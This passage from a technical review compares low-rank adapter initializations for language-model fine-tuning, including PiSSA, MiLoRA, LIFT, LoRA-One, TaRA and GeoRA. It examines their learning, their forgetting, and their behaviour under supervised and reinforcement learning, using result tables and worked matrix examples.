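PiSSA's failure on LLaMA was more obvious after training on commonsense questions. It scored 28.3 percent on HellaSwag, one of the tasks in its training data, where guessing gives 25. Its scores on tasks outside the training data are therefore weak evidence about which knowledge the principal components hold. But when the group trained LLaMA on programming at the same learning rate, 2e-4, PiSSA scored higher than MiLoRA on the programming tests and retained only about 0.6 points less on average.

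MiLoRA also sometimes failed to preserve an ability. After commonsense training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 58.6 percent of the programming tasks in MBPP with LoRA, 59.6 percent with OPLoRA at k = 16, and only 2.6 percent with MiLoRA. A drop that large may be due more to a change in how the model formats its answers than to a loss of programming knowledge.

Another comparison is doubtful because LoRA and OPLoRA with k = 16 have identical scores on all three retention tests for LLaMA 2-7B after commonsense training. One set may be a copying error.

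Xiong and Xie also measured the share of each update that lay in the top output directions of W. In the query matrix they examined, PiSSA had the largest share, and methods with a smaller share generally retained more. This fits their explanation, but six methods and one matrix are too few to separate the effect of direction from the other differences between the methods. OPLoRA's protection also slows training, which took 6 hours and 12 minutes on the commonsense data, about an hour longer than with LoRA.

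### Protecting the directions that inputs use

OPLoRA selects which components to protect by singular value alone, so it doesn't account for how strongly inputs activate them. LoRA-Null and one mode of CorDA select what to protect using sample inputs instead.

As Xiong and Xie describe it, LoRA-Null looks for the null space of a layer's inputs, the directions in which representative inputs have no component. It projects the pretrained weights onto this space and builds the starting adapter from the result. If every row of A is perpendicular to an old input x, then Ax is zero and the adapter doesn't change the output for x, however large B becomes. In practice, inputs usually have a small component in every direction, so the method has to use directions in which their components are small rather than zero. LoRA-Null sets these directions at the start, so its protection weakens if training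 turns the rows of A towards the old inputs.

CorDA uses the inputs as well as the weights to rank components. It collects inputs X from text that represents the knowledge to preserve, calculates C = XXᵀ, and decomposes WC instead of W. It then multiplies by the inverse of C so that the components again add up to W. Like MiLoRA, CorDA in its knowledge-preserving mode starts the adapter from the smallest components and freezes the rest.

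The methods differ in the example from the section on deletion, where the inputs to diag(10, 3, 0.1) had total sizes of 1, 1 and 100 along the three directions. C is then diag(1, 1, 10,000), and WC is diag(10, 3, 1,000). MiLoRA would train the third component, which has the smallest singular value but receives by far the strongest inputs. CorDA would freeze the third component and train the second. OPLoRA with k = 1 would protect only the first, so the third could still change.

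Input-based protection is more precise in principle, but it depends on the sample of inputs. Text about history may not activate the directions a model needs for programming, so the method could treat those directions as free to change. Protection based on W alone needs no data and doesn't favour one ability over another, but it can miss small components that matter.

The available comparison doesn't favour the input-based approach. In the mathematics experiment, LoRA-Null did nearly as well as MiLoRA and OPLoRA at retaining LLaMA's other abilities, but it retained 4.5 points less than plain LoRA on Qwen. After commonsense training, it also retained less programming ability than LoRA on both models. But LoRA-Null learned less mathematics than LoRA on Qwen too, so the shared settings may not have suited it. Xiong and Xie didn't test CorDA.

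Another way to protect old knowledge is to keep training on it. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that including 1 percent pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture was enough to prevent forgetting, measured by loss on the pretraining data. This method requires access to pretraining data, but it doesn't require deciding in advance which components or directions hold the knowledge.

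## Middle components, principal weights and directions taken from task data

PiSSA starts an adapter from the largest singular components and MiLoRA from the smallest, but an adapter can also start from others. In Wang and colleagues' own test of MiLoRA, adapters initialized with randomly sampled components, most of them from the middle of the ranking, scored within a point of those initialized with the smallest ones in mathematics. The singular values of W may not be the right way to rank components, since they contain no information about the new task.

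### Starting in the middle of the ranking

Quercia and colleagues turned the starting position into a setting. For a position s and a rank r, their adapter starts from r consecutive components:

BA = σₛ₊₁uₛ₊₁vₛ₊₁ᵀ + … + σₛ₊ᵣuₛ₊ᵣvₛ₊ᵣᵀ

The rest of W stays frozen. Setting s to zero gives PiSSA, and setting it as high as possible gives MiLoRA.

The vision model in the main image experiments had weight matrices with 768 components, and the adapters had rank 32. The results are averages over six of the 11 image sets.

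| Components trained | Accuracy on the new task | Points lost on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 (PiSSA) | 90.8 | 7.9 |
| 33 to 64 | 91.0 | 4.2 |
| 65 to 96 | 91.2 | 3.4 |
| 257 to 288 | 91.1 | 3.2 |
| 513 to 544 | 91.2 | 3.5 |
| 737 to 768 (MiLoRA) | 91.1 | 4.6 |
| None (LoRA) | 90.8 | 10.7 |

The starting position hardly affected learning but strongly affected forgetting, which was highest at the two ends. Starting 32 places below the top nearly halved forgetting. The pattern also appeared with ranks 8 and 64 and with a larger vision model, and it became stronger as training went on.

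Step size could explain PiSSA's forgetting but not MiLoRA's, because MiLoRA has the smallest factors and should therefore have forgotten least. To find the cause, Quercia and colleagues expressed each fine-tuned matrix W′ in the singular directions of the original matrix, as UᵀW′V. The diagonal entries of the result show how much each component grew or shrank, and the other entries show how much the components mixed. Training the largest or the smallest components changed the largest component more than training the middle ones did.

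They also deleted the original components one at a time. The damage fell steadily from the largest component to the smallest, which supports MiLoRA's premise that the model needs its smallest components least. MiLoRA's extra forgetting therefore seems to come from changes its adapter made elsewhere in the matrix. This may be because small factors can turn away from their starting directions in few steps, and these runs were very long (a million steps on CIFAR-100, from 200 epochs at a batch size of 10). They didn't test this explanation.

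For language, they trained rank-128 adapters on LLaMA 2-7B. Each cell gives accuracy, then the forgetting score.

| First component trained | Mathematics | Programming | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,025 | 42.8 / 3.84 | 41.7 / 3.63 | 84.6 / 3.17 |
| 2,049 | 42.5 / 3.64 | 42.4 / 3.70 | 84.5 / 3.14 |
| 3,073 | 43.0 / 3.61 | 41.2 / 3.44 | 84.4 / 3.14 |

The best averages for either PiSSA or MiLoRA under any tested setting were 40.2 in mathematics, 39.4 in programming and 84.3 in commonsense reasoning. Fine-tuning the middle components therefore scored about three points higher in mathematics and programming. It didn't always cause less forgetting, since PiSSA at its original low learning rate had a forgetting score of 3.26 in mathematics.

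Quercia and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each method. The results in the table come from the set-up with the raised rate, which they describe as the highest stable rate, although some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs failed at it. MiLoRA's mathematics average there was 32.03 with a standard deviation of 21.36, which four runs would give if three scored about 42.7 and one scored zero. If so, its successful runs did as well as the middle components. For PiSSA in mathematics, they tried no rate between 2e-5 and the raised one, although *Learning Rate Matters* found PiSSA's best rate for the same model in that range. These results show that the middle components tolerate a high learning rate better, but not that they reach a higher peak accuracy.

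### Training the largest entries of a low-rank reconstruction

Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, offer evidence for the large components that doesn't depend on an adapter. Their method, low-rank informed sparse fine-tuning (LIFT), trains about 5 percent of the entries of W. It computes the best rank-r approximation of W, then selects the positions where that approximation has its largest absolute values. Training changes the entries of W at those positions, which Liu and colleagues call principal weights. They repeat the selection at intervals because the approximation changes during training.

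A small example shows how this differs from selecting singular directions. Let W have the rows (7.2, 4.6) and (0.4, 7.2). Its singular values are 10 and 5, and its best rank-one approximation has the rows (4.8, 6.4) and (3.6, 4.8). The largest entry of the approximation is at the top right, so LIFT would train that entry of W. Its value in W is only 4.6, so selecting the largest entry of W itself would pick one of the 7.2s instead. Changing the top-right entry affects both singular components and the cross terms between them. Only 41 percent of the change, measured by squared size, is in the largest component.

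LIFT uses the principal components to choose which weights to train, but it doesn't confine training to their directions. Its updates have a much higher rank than those of an adapter. In some feed-forward matrices, the rank was almost the same as with full fine-tuning.

The table gives average accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. The arithmetic results cover seven tests, and the commonsense result covers eight.

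| Task | Model | LoRA | PiSSA | Full fine-tuning | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA 2-7B | 81.25 | 82.36 | 83.53 | 84.66 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA 3.2-3B | 75.71 | 75.69 | 76.45 | 77.06 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA 2-7B | 72.93 | 73.03 | 72.79 | 73.74 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA 3-8B | 79.44 | 80.42 | 80.18 | 81.78 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA 2-7B | 71.78 | 71.26 | 70.61 | 72.53 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA 3-8B | 74.44 | 75.19 | 74.81 | 75.85 |

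LIFT has the highest average in every row, though PiSSA scored higher on GSM8K with two of the three models in the arithmetic rows. The StrategyQA comparison is the fairest, because Liu and colleagues searched over learning rates as well as the number of trained parameters for each method. LIFT led the next best method there by less than 0.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, LIFT beat full fine-tuning by 2.0 points (about four questions) with a small Qwen model and by 1.5 points (about three questions) with a larger one.

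In a more direct test of large against small components, Liu and colleagues selected entries from reconstructions that kept the largest components, the smallest, a random set, or a mixture of largest and smallest. The largest gave the best average score on the arithmetic tasks with LLaMA 2-7B. This test avoids the main problem with comparing PiSSA and MiLoRA at a shared learning rate, because LIFT has no factors of length √σ and AdamW moves all the selected entries by similar amounts.

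It may not avoid every effect of size, however. Entries that are large in a low-rank matrix tend to share rows and columns, so many small changes to them can add up to a large change in one direction. Liu and colleagues observed this even in random matrices, where noise added to the entries LIFT selects raised the largest singular value much more than the same noise added to other entries. Random matrices contain no knowledge, so the arrangement of the entries must be enough to cause the effect.

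This also complicates their evidence that the model depends on its principal weights. When they added noise to these weights in LLaMA 2-7B, the model no longer completed a sentence about Madrid's country with "Spain", while adding noise to other selections of weights had little effect. The damage may come from the importance of the principal weights, their arrangement, or both.

LIFT's results on forgetting are harder to reconcile with the argument for MiLoRA. After arithmetic training, LLaMA 3.2-3B kept more of its commonsense ability with LIFT than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that LIFT forgets less because it leaves most entries unchanged. They didn't compare its forgetting with that of PiSSA or MiLoRA, but the result shows that using the large components to choose what to train doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting than LoRA or full fine-tuning.

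They also found that training only the query or key matrices worked much worse for arithmetic than training only the value or feed-forward matrices. Yet Shihab and colleagues had found that deleting the top query and key components severely damaged a similar model's mathematical ability, so a model can depend heavily on a matrix that is poorly suited to new learning.

### Matching the directions of the ideal update

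PiSSA, MiLoRA and LIFT all rank parts of W before training provides any information about the task. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, analyse a start that uses the task instead. They assume that the best weights for the new task are W + Δ, where Δ is an unknown matrix of low rank. For a single linear layer with squared error, the negative gradient at the start of training is

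−G = ΔC

Here C is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs x. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, C is close to the identity matrix, so −G is close to Δ. The leading singular directions of the first gradient are then nearly those of the ideal update, regardless of W's singular values.

If W is again diag(10, 3, 0.1) and the ideal update changes only entry (1,2), a rank-one PiSSA adapter can change this entry on its first step, but a rank-one MiLoRA adapter can't. If the ideal update changes only entry (2,3), the opposite is true. An adapter built from the gradient starts with the right directions in both cases.

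Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough training examples, a start built from the gradient has only a small error relative to Δ. They also prove that, in this linear model, ordinary LoRA finds the same directions without such a start. After the first step, the columns of B always lie in the output directions of the gradient. If A starts small enough, it turns towards the gradient's input directions. The number of steps this takes grows with the logarithm of the input width and falls as the learning rate rises. A higher learning rate would therefore shorten the period in which a good start helps, which may be one reason tuned LoRA can match methods with better starts.

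The theory is limited because real inputs do not vary equally in all directions, and the gradient exaggerates the directions in which they are strong. Suppose C is diag(1, 1, 10,000) and Δ has 1 in entry (1,2) and 0.01 in entry (2,3). The gradient then has sizes of 1 and 100 in those entries, so its leading directions belong to the less important part of the update.

The proof for a nonlinear model also assumes that the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors. This makes all the singular values of W equal, so there is no distinction between principal and minor components in that part of the theory.

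### Starts from gradients

The method that follows from this theory, LoRA-One, decomposes the first gradient, G = USVᵀ, and starts from its r leading directions:

B = √γ·Uᵣ,  A = √γ·Vᵣᵀ

The constant γ sets the starting size, so the gradient supplies only directions. As in PiSSA, the frozen matrix is W minus the starting product. LoRA-One also rescales the gradient of each factor during training to correct for uneven singular values in the other factor.

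With rank-8 adapters on LLaMA 2-7B, LoRA-One scored 6.91 points higher than LoRA on GSM8K and 5.35 points higher on HumanEval. These gains combine the effects of its initialization and its rescaling. In a simpler test, T5-Base scored higher on two small language-understanding tasks after only one step of full gradient descent than after LoRA training.

The earlier method LoRA-GA also starts from singular directions of the first gradient but selects them differently. In *The Primacy of Magnitude*, LoRA-GA beat PiSSA on GSM8K by about eight points at rank 16 and three at rank 128, but only at PiSSA's original learning rate.

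### Starts from activations and curvature

A gradient requires correct answers as well as inputs. Explained variance adaptation (EVA), which Paischer, Hauzenberger and colleagues, in *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning via Explained Variance Adaptation*, introduced, needs only the inputs to each layer, also known as its activations. If the rows of X are these inputs and X = USVᵀ, EVA sets

A = Vᵣᵀ,  B = 0

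EVA starts by setting the rows of A to the r directions that account for the largest share of the inputs' squared size, and PivotLoRA starts in much the same way. Paischer and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this choice gives B the largest expected gradient of any A whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors. EVA also gives more rank to matrices whose inputs need more directions, and less to others.

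Computing the directions took at most 0.7 percent of the training time on LLaMA 2-7B, compared with 2.4 percent for LoRA-GA and 1.5 percent for PiSSA. Starting from the directions with the least variation worked worse.

Training-aware low-rank adaptation initialization (TaRA), from Kim and Park (2026), in *TaRA*, combines W with both kinds of task information. Let Σ_X be XXᵀ, where the columns of X are now the inputs to a layer. Let Σ_G be the corresponding matrix for the gradients at the layer's outputs. TaRA starts from

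BA = Σ_G⁻¹·SVDᵣ(Σ_G·W·Σ_X)·Σ_X⁻¹

SVDᵣ keeps the r largest singular components, so a component of W ranks highly if it receives strong inputs and the loss is sensitive to its output. If both Σ matrices are the identity, every input direction and every output direction counts equally, and the formula reduces to PiSSA's.

Suppose the inputs to the matrix diag(10, 3, 0.1) have total sizes of 1, 1 and 100, and its output gradients have total sizes of 1, 30 and 0.1. TaRA then decomposes diag(10, 2700, 10), so it selects the second component. If the second output's gradient is also strongly correlated with the third input, the methods start as follows.

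| Method | Information used | Output direction | Input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | W | first | first |
| MiLoRA | W | third | third |
| EVA | inputs | none, since B is zero | third |
| LoRA-One | gradient | second | third |
| TaRA | W, inputs and gradients | second | second |

LoRA-One's initialization links two directions from different singular components of W, so no single component, wherever it ranks, could produce it.

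Kim and Park derive TaRA by looking for a low-rank matrix whose gradient resembles that of W. This supports the initialization only indirectly, because the complete model is initially the same whichever components the adapter contains, and therefore so is the gradient G.

Kim and Park compared these methods using rank-128 adapters, except in the first row below. The mathematics and programming averages cover five tests with LLaMA 2-7B, and the commonsense averages cover eight.

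| Task | LoRA | PiSSA | LoRA-One | TaRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming, rank 32 | 22.87 | 26.50 | 28.35 | 29.33 |
| Mathematics and programming, rank 128 | 26.40 | 31.72 | 31.52 | 32.98 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA 2-7B | 68.13 | 77.89 | 78.72 | 78.90 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA 3.1-8B | 82.15 | 85.13 | 85.49 | 85.57 |
| Commonsense, Qwen3-8B | 85.67 | 87.24 | 87.64 | 87.25 |

TaRA scores 2.8 points higher than PiSSA at rank 32 but only 1.3 points higher at rank 128. A larger gap at low rank is plausible, since a small adapter has less room for directions the task doesn't need. On Qwen, the two methods score about the same.

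The learning rates make these differences hard to interpret. For mathematics and programming, LoRA, PiSSA and TaRA used a learning rate of 4e-5, while LoRA-One used 2e-4, the rate its inventors recommend. Each run had about 780 steps, as in the original PiSSA experiments, where LoRA's learning rate was much too low. LoRA's commonsense score of 68.13 on LLaMA 2-7B also suggests too little training, since other groups obtained between 77.6 and 84.4.

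### Task directions after tuning

Paischer and colleagues made a fairer comparison on GLUE, where they searched over learning rates and ranks. The table gives averages over eight tasks.

| Model | LoRA | PiSSA | LoRA-GA | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 89.6 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 89.9 |

EVA scores 0.7 points higher than PiSSA on both models but only 0.3 points higher than LoRA with random initialization, and part of that gain may come from how EVA distributes rank. LoRA-GA scores slightly higher than PiSSA on one model and slightly lower on the other, so using task data doesn't guarantee an advantage over PiSSA.

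Larger language models show a similar pattern. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, tuning removed LoRA-GA's lead over LoRA, though LoRA-One may be an exception. Subedi and colleagues found that directions from task data helped mainly when there were few training examples.

If initializations derived from the task still perform better after fair tuning, the useful directions depend on the task, and the ranking of singular components in W is at best a proxy for them. The evidence for this advantage is still weak when training data is plentiful. Equal results after fair tuning would not support the ranking either, because they would mean that training can find suitable directions from many starting points.

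The ranking in W could still be a useful proxy. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* found that fine-tuning acts mainly among the leading components, so PiSSA may often start near directions that training would use anyway. PiSSA also needs no sample of the task, and such a sample can mislead if the model is later used on different problems. Kim and Park trained LLaMA 2-7B on one collection of programming examples and tested it on HumanEval. When they moved both Σ matrices 30 percent of the way towards the identity, which brings TaRA closer to PiSSA, TaRA's score at rank 128 rose from 22.59 to 26.42 percent.

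## Reinforcement learning as a test of the two starting points

Most of the comparisons so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Many reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check. If one end of the singular value ranking were generally the right place for new learning, starting there should work better under both kinds of training. Under RLVR, however, PiSSA and MiLoRA have both often done worse than plain LoRA, and PiSSA has sometimes ruined the model.

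### A different training signal

In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example answer is a target. RLVR has no example answers. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and the check gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

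Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones with a weight of 0.58. The check can't show which step of a wrong answer was the mistake. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

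RLVR algorithms also limit each step. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, stops pushing a token's probability further once it has risen by 28 percent or fallen by 20 percent since the model wrote the answer. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, and it may train the model on answers that the model would almost never have written itself.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent unchanged. The difference also appeared within a single model, Klear-Reasoner-8B, where the supervised stage left 0.6 percent of the weights unchanged and the subsequent reinforcement learning stage left 69.5 percent unchanged.

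Five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms also tended to change the same weights. In a middle layer, two runs both changed 55 to 60 percent of the weights that either one changed, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance.

Similarly, reinforcement learning hardly changed the singular values and turned the leading singular directions only slightly, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. One comparison used two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, so the difference isn't simply that one version had learned more.

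Zhu and colleagues then looked at principal weights, the entries that LIFT selects from a low-rank reconstruction of the matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than expected by chance, and entries with small values more often. They conclude that RLVR learns "off the principals", while supervised fine-tuning targets the principal directions.

### The three-part explanation

Their explanation begins with the small steps of reinforcement learning. Let K be the largest change that one step may make to the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. (This is the quantity that came to 0.51 in the earlier example of forgetting.) Let μ be the lowest sensitivity of those probabilities to the weights, over the directions in which the weights move. For small steps, the size of the weight change is then at most about

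√(2K/μ)

Cutting K to a quarter therefore halves the limit.

The geometry of the pretrained model determines how far the weights can move in each direction within this limit. If a small step in one direction changes the outputs 100 times as much as an equal step in another, by the same quadratic measure, the weights can move only a tenth as far in the first direction. Zhu and colleagues argue that the outputs are more sensitive to movement in the principal directions, so updates go in other directions.

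Finally, BFloat16 rounds away small changes, and larger weights need larger changes to register. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00006, while a weight of 0.0002 needs a change of only about 0.0000005. When the group raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged did change. The group therefore treats limited precision as exaggerating the pattern rather than causing it.

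The explanation is plausible, but parts of it are hard to distinguish from an effect of the updates' overall size. By a standard theorem, the sine of the angle by which the top k directions turn is at most the size of ΔW divided by the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁. For diag(10, 3, 0.1) and k = 1, the gap is 7, so any update of size 0.07, whatever its direction, can turn the top singular direction by at most 0.6 degrees. The leading directions could therefore be stable simply because reinforcement learning made smaller changes.

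The evidence from principal weights is more specific, but rounding affects it too. Principal weights tend to be large, so they need larger updates before their stored values change. Zhu and colleagues also found that many of the principal weights that reinforcement learning did change were small, as expected from rounding alone. They used principal weights as a substitute for sensitivity, because measuring sensitivity directly takes too much computation for models that write long answers.

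### The rotation test and selective training

To test whether the pretrained geometry determines where updates occur, Zhu and colleagues rearranged two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, the output matrix takes as input numbers that the value matrix produces. Rotating one matrix and applying the matching rotation to the other changes their individual entries, but the two rotations cancel. They did this in layer 25, and in layer 20 they also reordered the attention heads.

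They then trained the altered model and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others. This shows that the positions depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged. It is weaker evidence about principal directions, because a rotation leaves a matrix's singular values unchanged and turns its singular vectors with it. If training avoided the principal components before the rotation, it could still avoid them afterwards by changing weights at different positions.

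A second experiment tested the weights more directly by training only some of them. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and averaged the scores over four mathematics tests.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
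| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the principal half of the weights gave the lowest scores, about 1.5 points below the other half, although both halves contain the same number of weights. This is the opposite of what LIFT found in supervised fine-tuning. But the gap is small for a comparison of single runs, and three of the four tests have only 30 or 40 questions each. Training the principal half also still improved the model, by 1.6 points between steps 320 and 500.

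Zhu and colleagues also compared PiSSA with LoRA on the same small model. They tried ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and learning rates of 1e-5, 5e-5 and 1e-4, for 200 steps each. PiSSA had no clear advantage, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA. They found the same with Llama 3.2-3B at rank 64.

They argue that a higher learning rate forces PiSSA's updates into the principal directions that reinforcement learning avoids. However, PiSSA's singular values also make its steps larger, and it needed a lower learning rate than LoRA in supervised fine-tuning too. Larger steps alone could therefore explain why PiSSA collapses earlier than LoRA at the same learning rate.

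### MiLoRA and the benchmark of adapters

If RLVR updates weights away from the principal directions, MiLoRA should suit it well. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a comparison of more than twelve methods. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 17,400 mathematics questions for 1,024 steps, with eight answers per question and adapters of rank 32. The next table includes DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the lengths of a matrix's columns separately from their directions.

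| Method | Reported average | Plain mean of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

PiSSA lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. MiLoRA's reward rose at first and then fell, and it ended far below the untrained model. The reported averages aren't plain means of the six listed scores, and LoRA's two-point gain over the untrained model disappears with plain means. The failures of PiSSA and MiLoRA are far too large for the choice of average to matter.

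The off-principal account would lead us to expect PiSSA to fail, but not MiLoRA. Yin and colleagues found that MiLoRA's updates had a sharp peak at the principal components, much like PiSSA's, while those of full fine-tuning were spread evenly across all components. They argue that because the smallest singular values are close to zero, MiLoRA's adapter starts with no real bias towards the minor directions, and the gradient then pulls it towards the principal ones.

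This explanation is incomplete. LoRA's product BA starts at exactly zero, yet LoRA did not collapse. If the gradient pointed mainly along the principal directions, the updates from LoRA and full fine-tuning should also have moved towards them, but full fine-tuning's updates showed no such peak.

MiLoRA's starting values are not negligible in this model either. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* reports an average size of 5.11 for MiLoRA's starting product at rank 16. In the feed-forward matrices that the researchers examined, the average of the 16 smallest singular values ranged from 0.46 to 1.73.

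The same researchers also disagree about where MiLoRA's training ends up. They found the trained adapter concentrated on the minor directions, but they measured the whole product BA, including the minor components it started with. The update is only the difference between the final and starting products, so part of the concentration they found was present before training. They also measured only the strength of links between matching input and output directions, which misses an update that links, say, the third input direction to the first output direction.

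Movement towards the principal directions may not be specific to reinforcement learning, or harmful enough to cause a collapse. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the work that introduced SDC-LoRA, a method designed to reduce forgetting. That work found that updates can drift towards the principal directions even from MiLoRA's starting point.

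### The shared learning rate

Yin and colleagues trained all their adapters at a constant learning rate of 1e-5 and reported results at other rates only for LoRA. They also set the scale α/r to 2, whereas Meng and colleagues used 1 for PiSSA, and the higher scale makes the adapter's steps even larger. Their results therefore don't show how well PiSSA or MiLoRA would do at its own best learning rate.

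Neither method collapsed at a learning rate ten times lower, 1e-6, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used in *GeoRA*. They trained two models with about eight billion parameters each on mathematics, using GRPO and rank-16 adapters. Their method, also called GeoRA, makes a filtered copy of W that keeps only entries with small values in W or in its low-rank reconstruction, and starts the adapter from the largest components of that copy. In the table, "learned" is the mean score on four mathematics tests, and "retained" is the mean score on five tests of other abilities.

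| Model | Measure | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA | GeoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Learned | 31.4 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| | Retained | 62.6 | 59.3 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Learned | 21.7 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 24.5 |
| | Retained | 62.3 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 62.9 |

Before training, the models scored 26.5 and 16.5 on the mathematics tests, so every adapter had learned something. PiSSA learned the most of the three older methods and retained the least. One would also expect this if PiSSA simply took larger steps at a low learning rate. The differences in learning are small for single runs, but they go in the opposite direction from those in the earlier benchmark.

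In a separate learning-rate sweep on Qwen3-4B, PiSSA and MiLoRA deteriorated quickly as the rate rose, and PiSSA collapsed late in training at 5e-5. LoRA's reward also fell at the highest rates. GeoRA tolerated a wider range, which the GeoRA paper attributes to the method's choice of directions. However, starting GeoRA from the smallest components of the filtered copy gave worse results than a random start, even though the method is designed to avoid the principal weights.

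Training under RLVR can also collapse with ordinary LoRA, which doesn't start from singular components. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on difficult mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3 percent at rank 1 and 73.1 percent at rank 64, but only 4.7 percent at rank 128 and 2.3 percent at rank 256. With larger batches of 128 and 256, the collapse already occurred at rank 64, for both random seeds tested.

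They began with a base model without supervised fine-tuning for the task, so it had to learn both the answer format and the mathematics from the same reward. They also found that, at a batch size of 64, every method collapsed with a constant learning rate, and that warming the rate up briefly and then gradually lowering it prevented the collapse. Yin and colleagues had used a constant rate without warm-up, but they started from a model that could already reason in the required format.

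Kazakov and Javat note that an earlier report from Thinking Machines Lab found that constant learning rates were stable with large batches and saw no collapse at high ranks. They attribute the disagreement to the combination of batch size, number of steps, schedule and other settings. PiSSA's near-zero score could also depend on the combination of settings, in which case it would be weak evidence about what the principal components do in the model.

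### Principal and minor directions without the singular values

The orthonormal starts in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* allow a fairer comparison of directions. LoRA-RLPO sets the rows of A to the r principal input directions, and LoRA-RLMO sets them to the r minor ones:

LoRA-RLPO: A = V_topᵀ, B = 0

LoRA-RLMO: A = V_bottomᵀ, B = 0

The rows of A all have length one, and the product BA starts at zero in both cases, so W needs no correction. On the first step, plain gradient descent changes the weights by −ηG·AᵀA. For diag(10, 3, 0.1) and r = 1, LoRA-RLPO can change the three entries in the first column, and LoRA-RLMO can change the three in the third. Each of these entries changes by the same amount as it would under full fine-tuning. By contrast, PiSSA and MiLoRA can both change two of the same entries, but PiSSA's steps on them are 100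 times as large.

The researchers, one of whom was lead author on *The Path Not Taken*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as before with DAPO for 500 steps, gradually reducing the learning rate from 1e-5. They also trained a larger model on mathematics and a third model on programming. The mathematics scores are averages over GSM8K, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and three years of AIME, a high school competition with 30 problems.

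| Model and task | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA | LoRA-RLPO (principal) | LoRA-RLMO (minor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 62.4 | 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 30.4 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, programming | 43.4 | – | – | 45.7 | 46.1 |

On the small model, PiSSA reached 4.6 percent accuracy, while LoRA-RLPO reached 65.0 percent using the same principal input directions. The LoRA-RLPO adapter stayed close to those directions throughout training, so it didn't succeed by leaving them. This is strong evidence that RLVR can learn through the principal input directions and that PiSSA fails for some other reason.

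The choice between principal and minor directions made much less difference. On the small model, LoRA-RLPO led LoRA-RLMO by 1.3 points, less than the 1.6-point standard deviation of LoRA-RLMO's score. On the larger model the gap was 3.5 points, but more than half of it came from GSM8K, where LoRA-RLMO's score varied by 12 points between runs. In programming, the minor directions were slightly ahead.

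These results do not support a general advantage for minor directions under RLVR. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from both starting points, and GSM8K accuracy was 29.7 percent with the principal directions and 33.6 percent with the minor ones. In mathematics, the rankings under both training methods were the reverse of what we would expect if reinforcement learning favoured the minor directions and supervised fine-tuning the principal ones. The supervised scores are a weak measure of mathematical ability because they are low partly due to the test's strict answer format.

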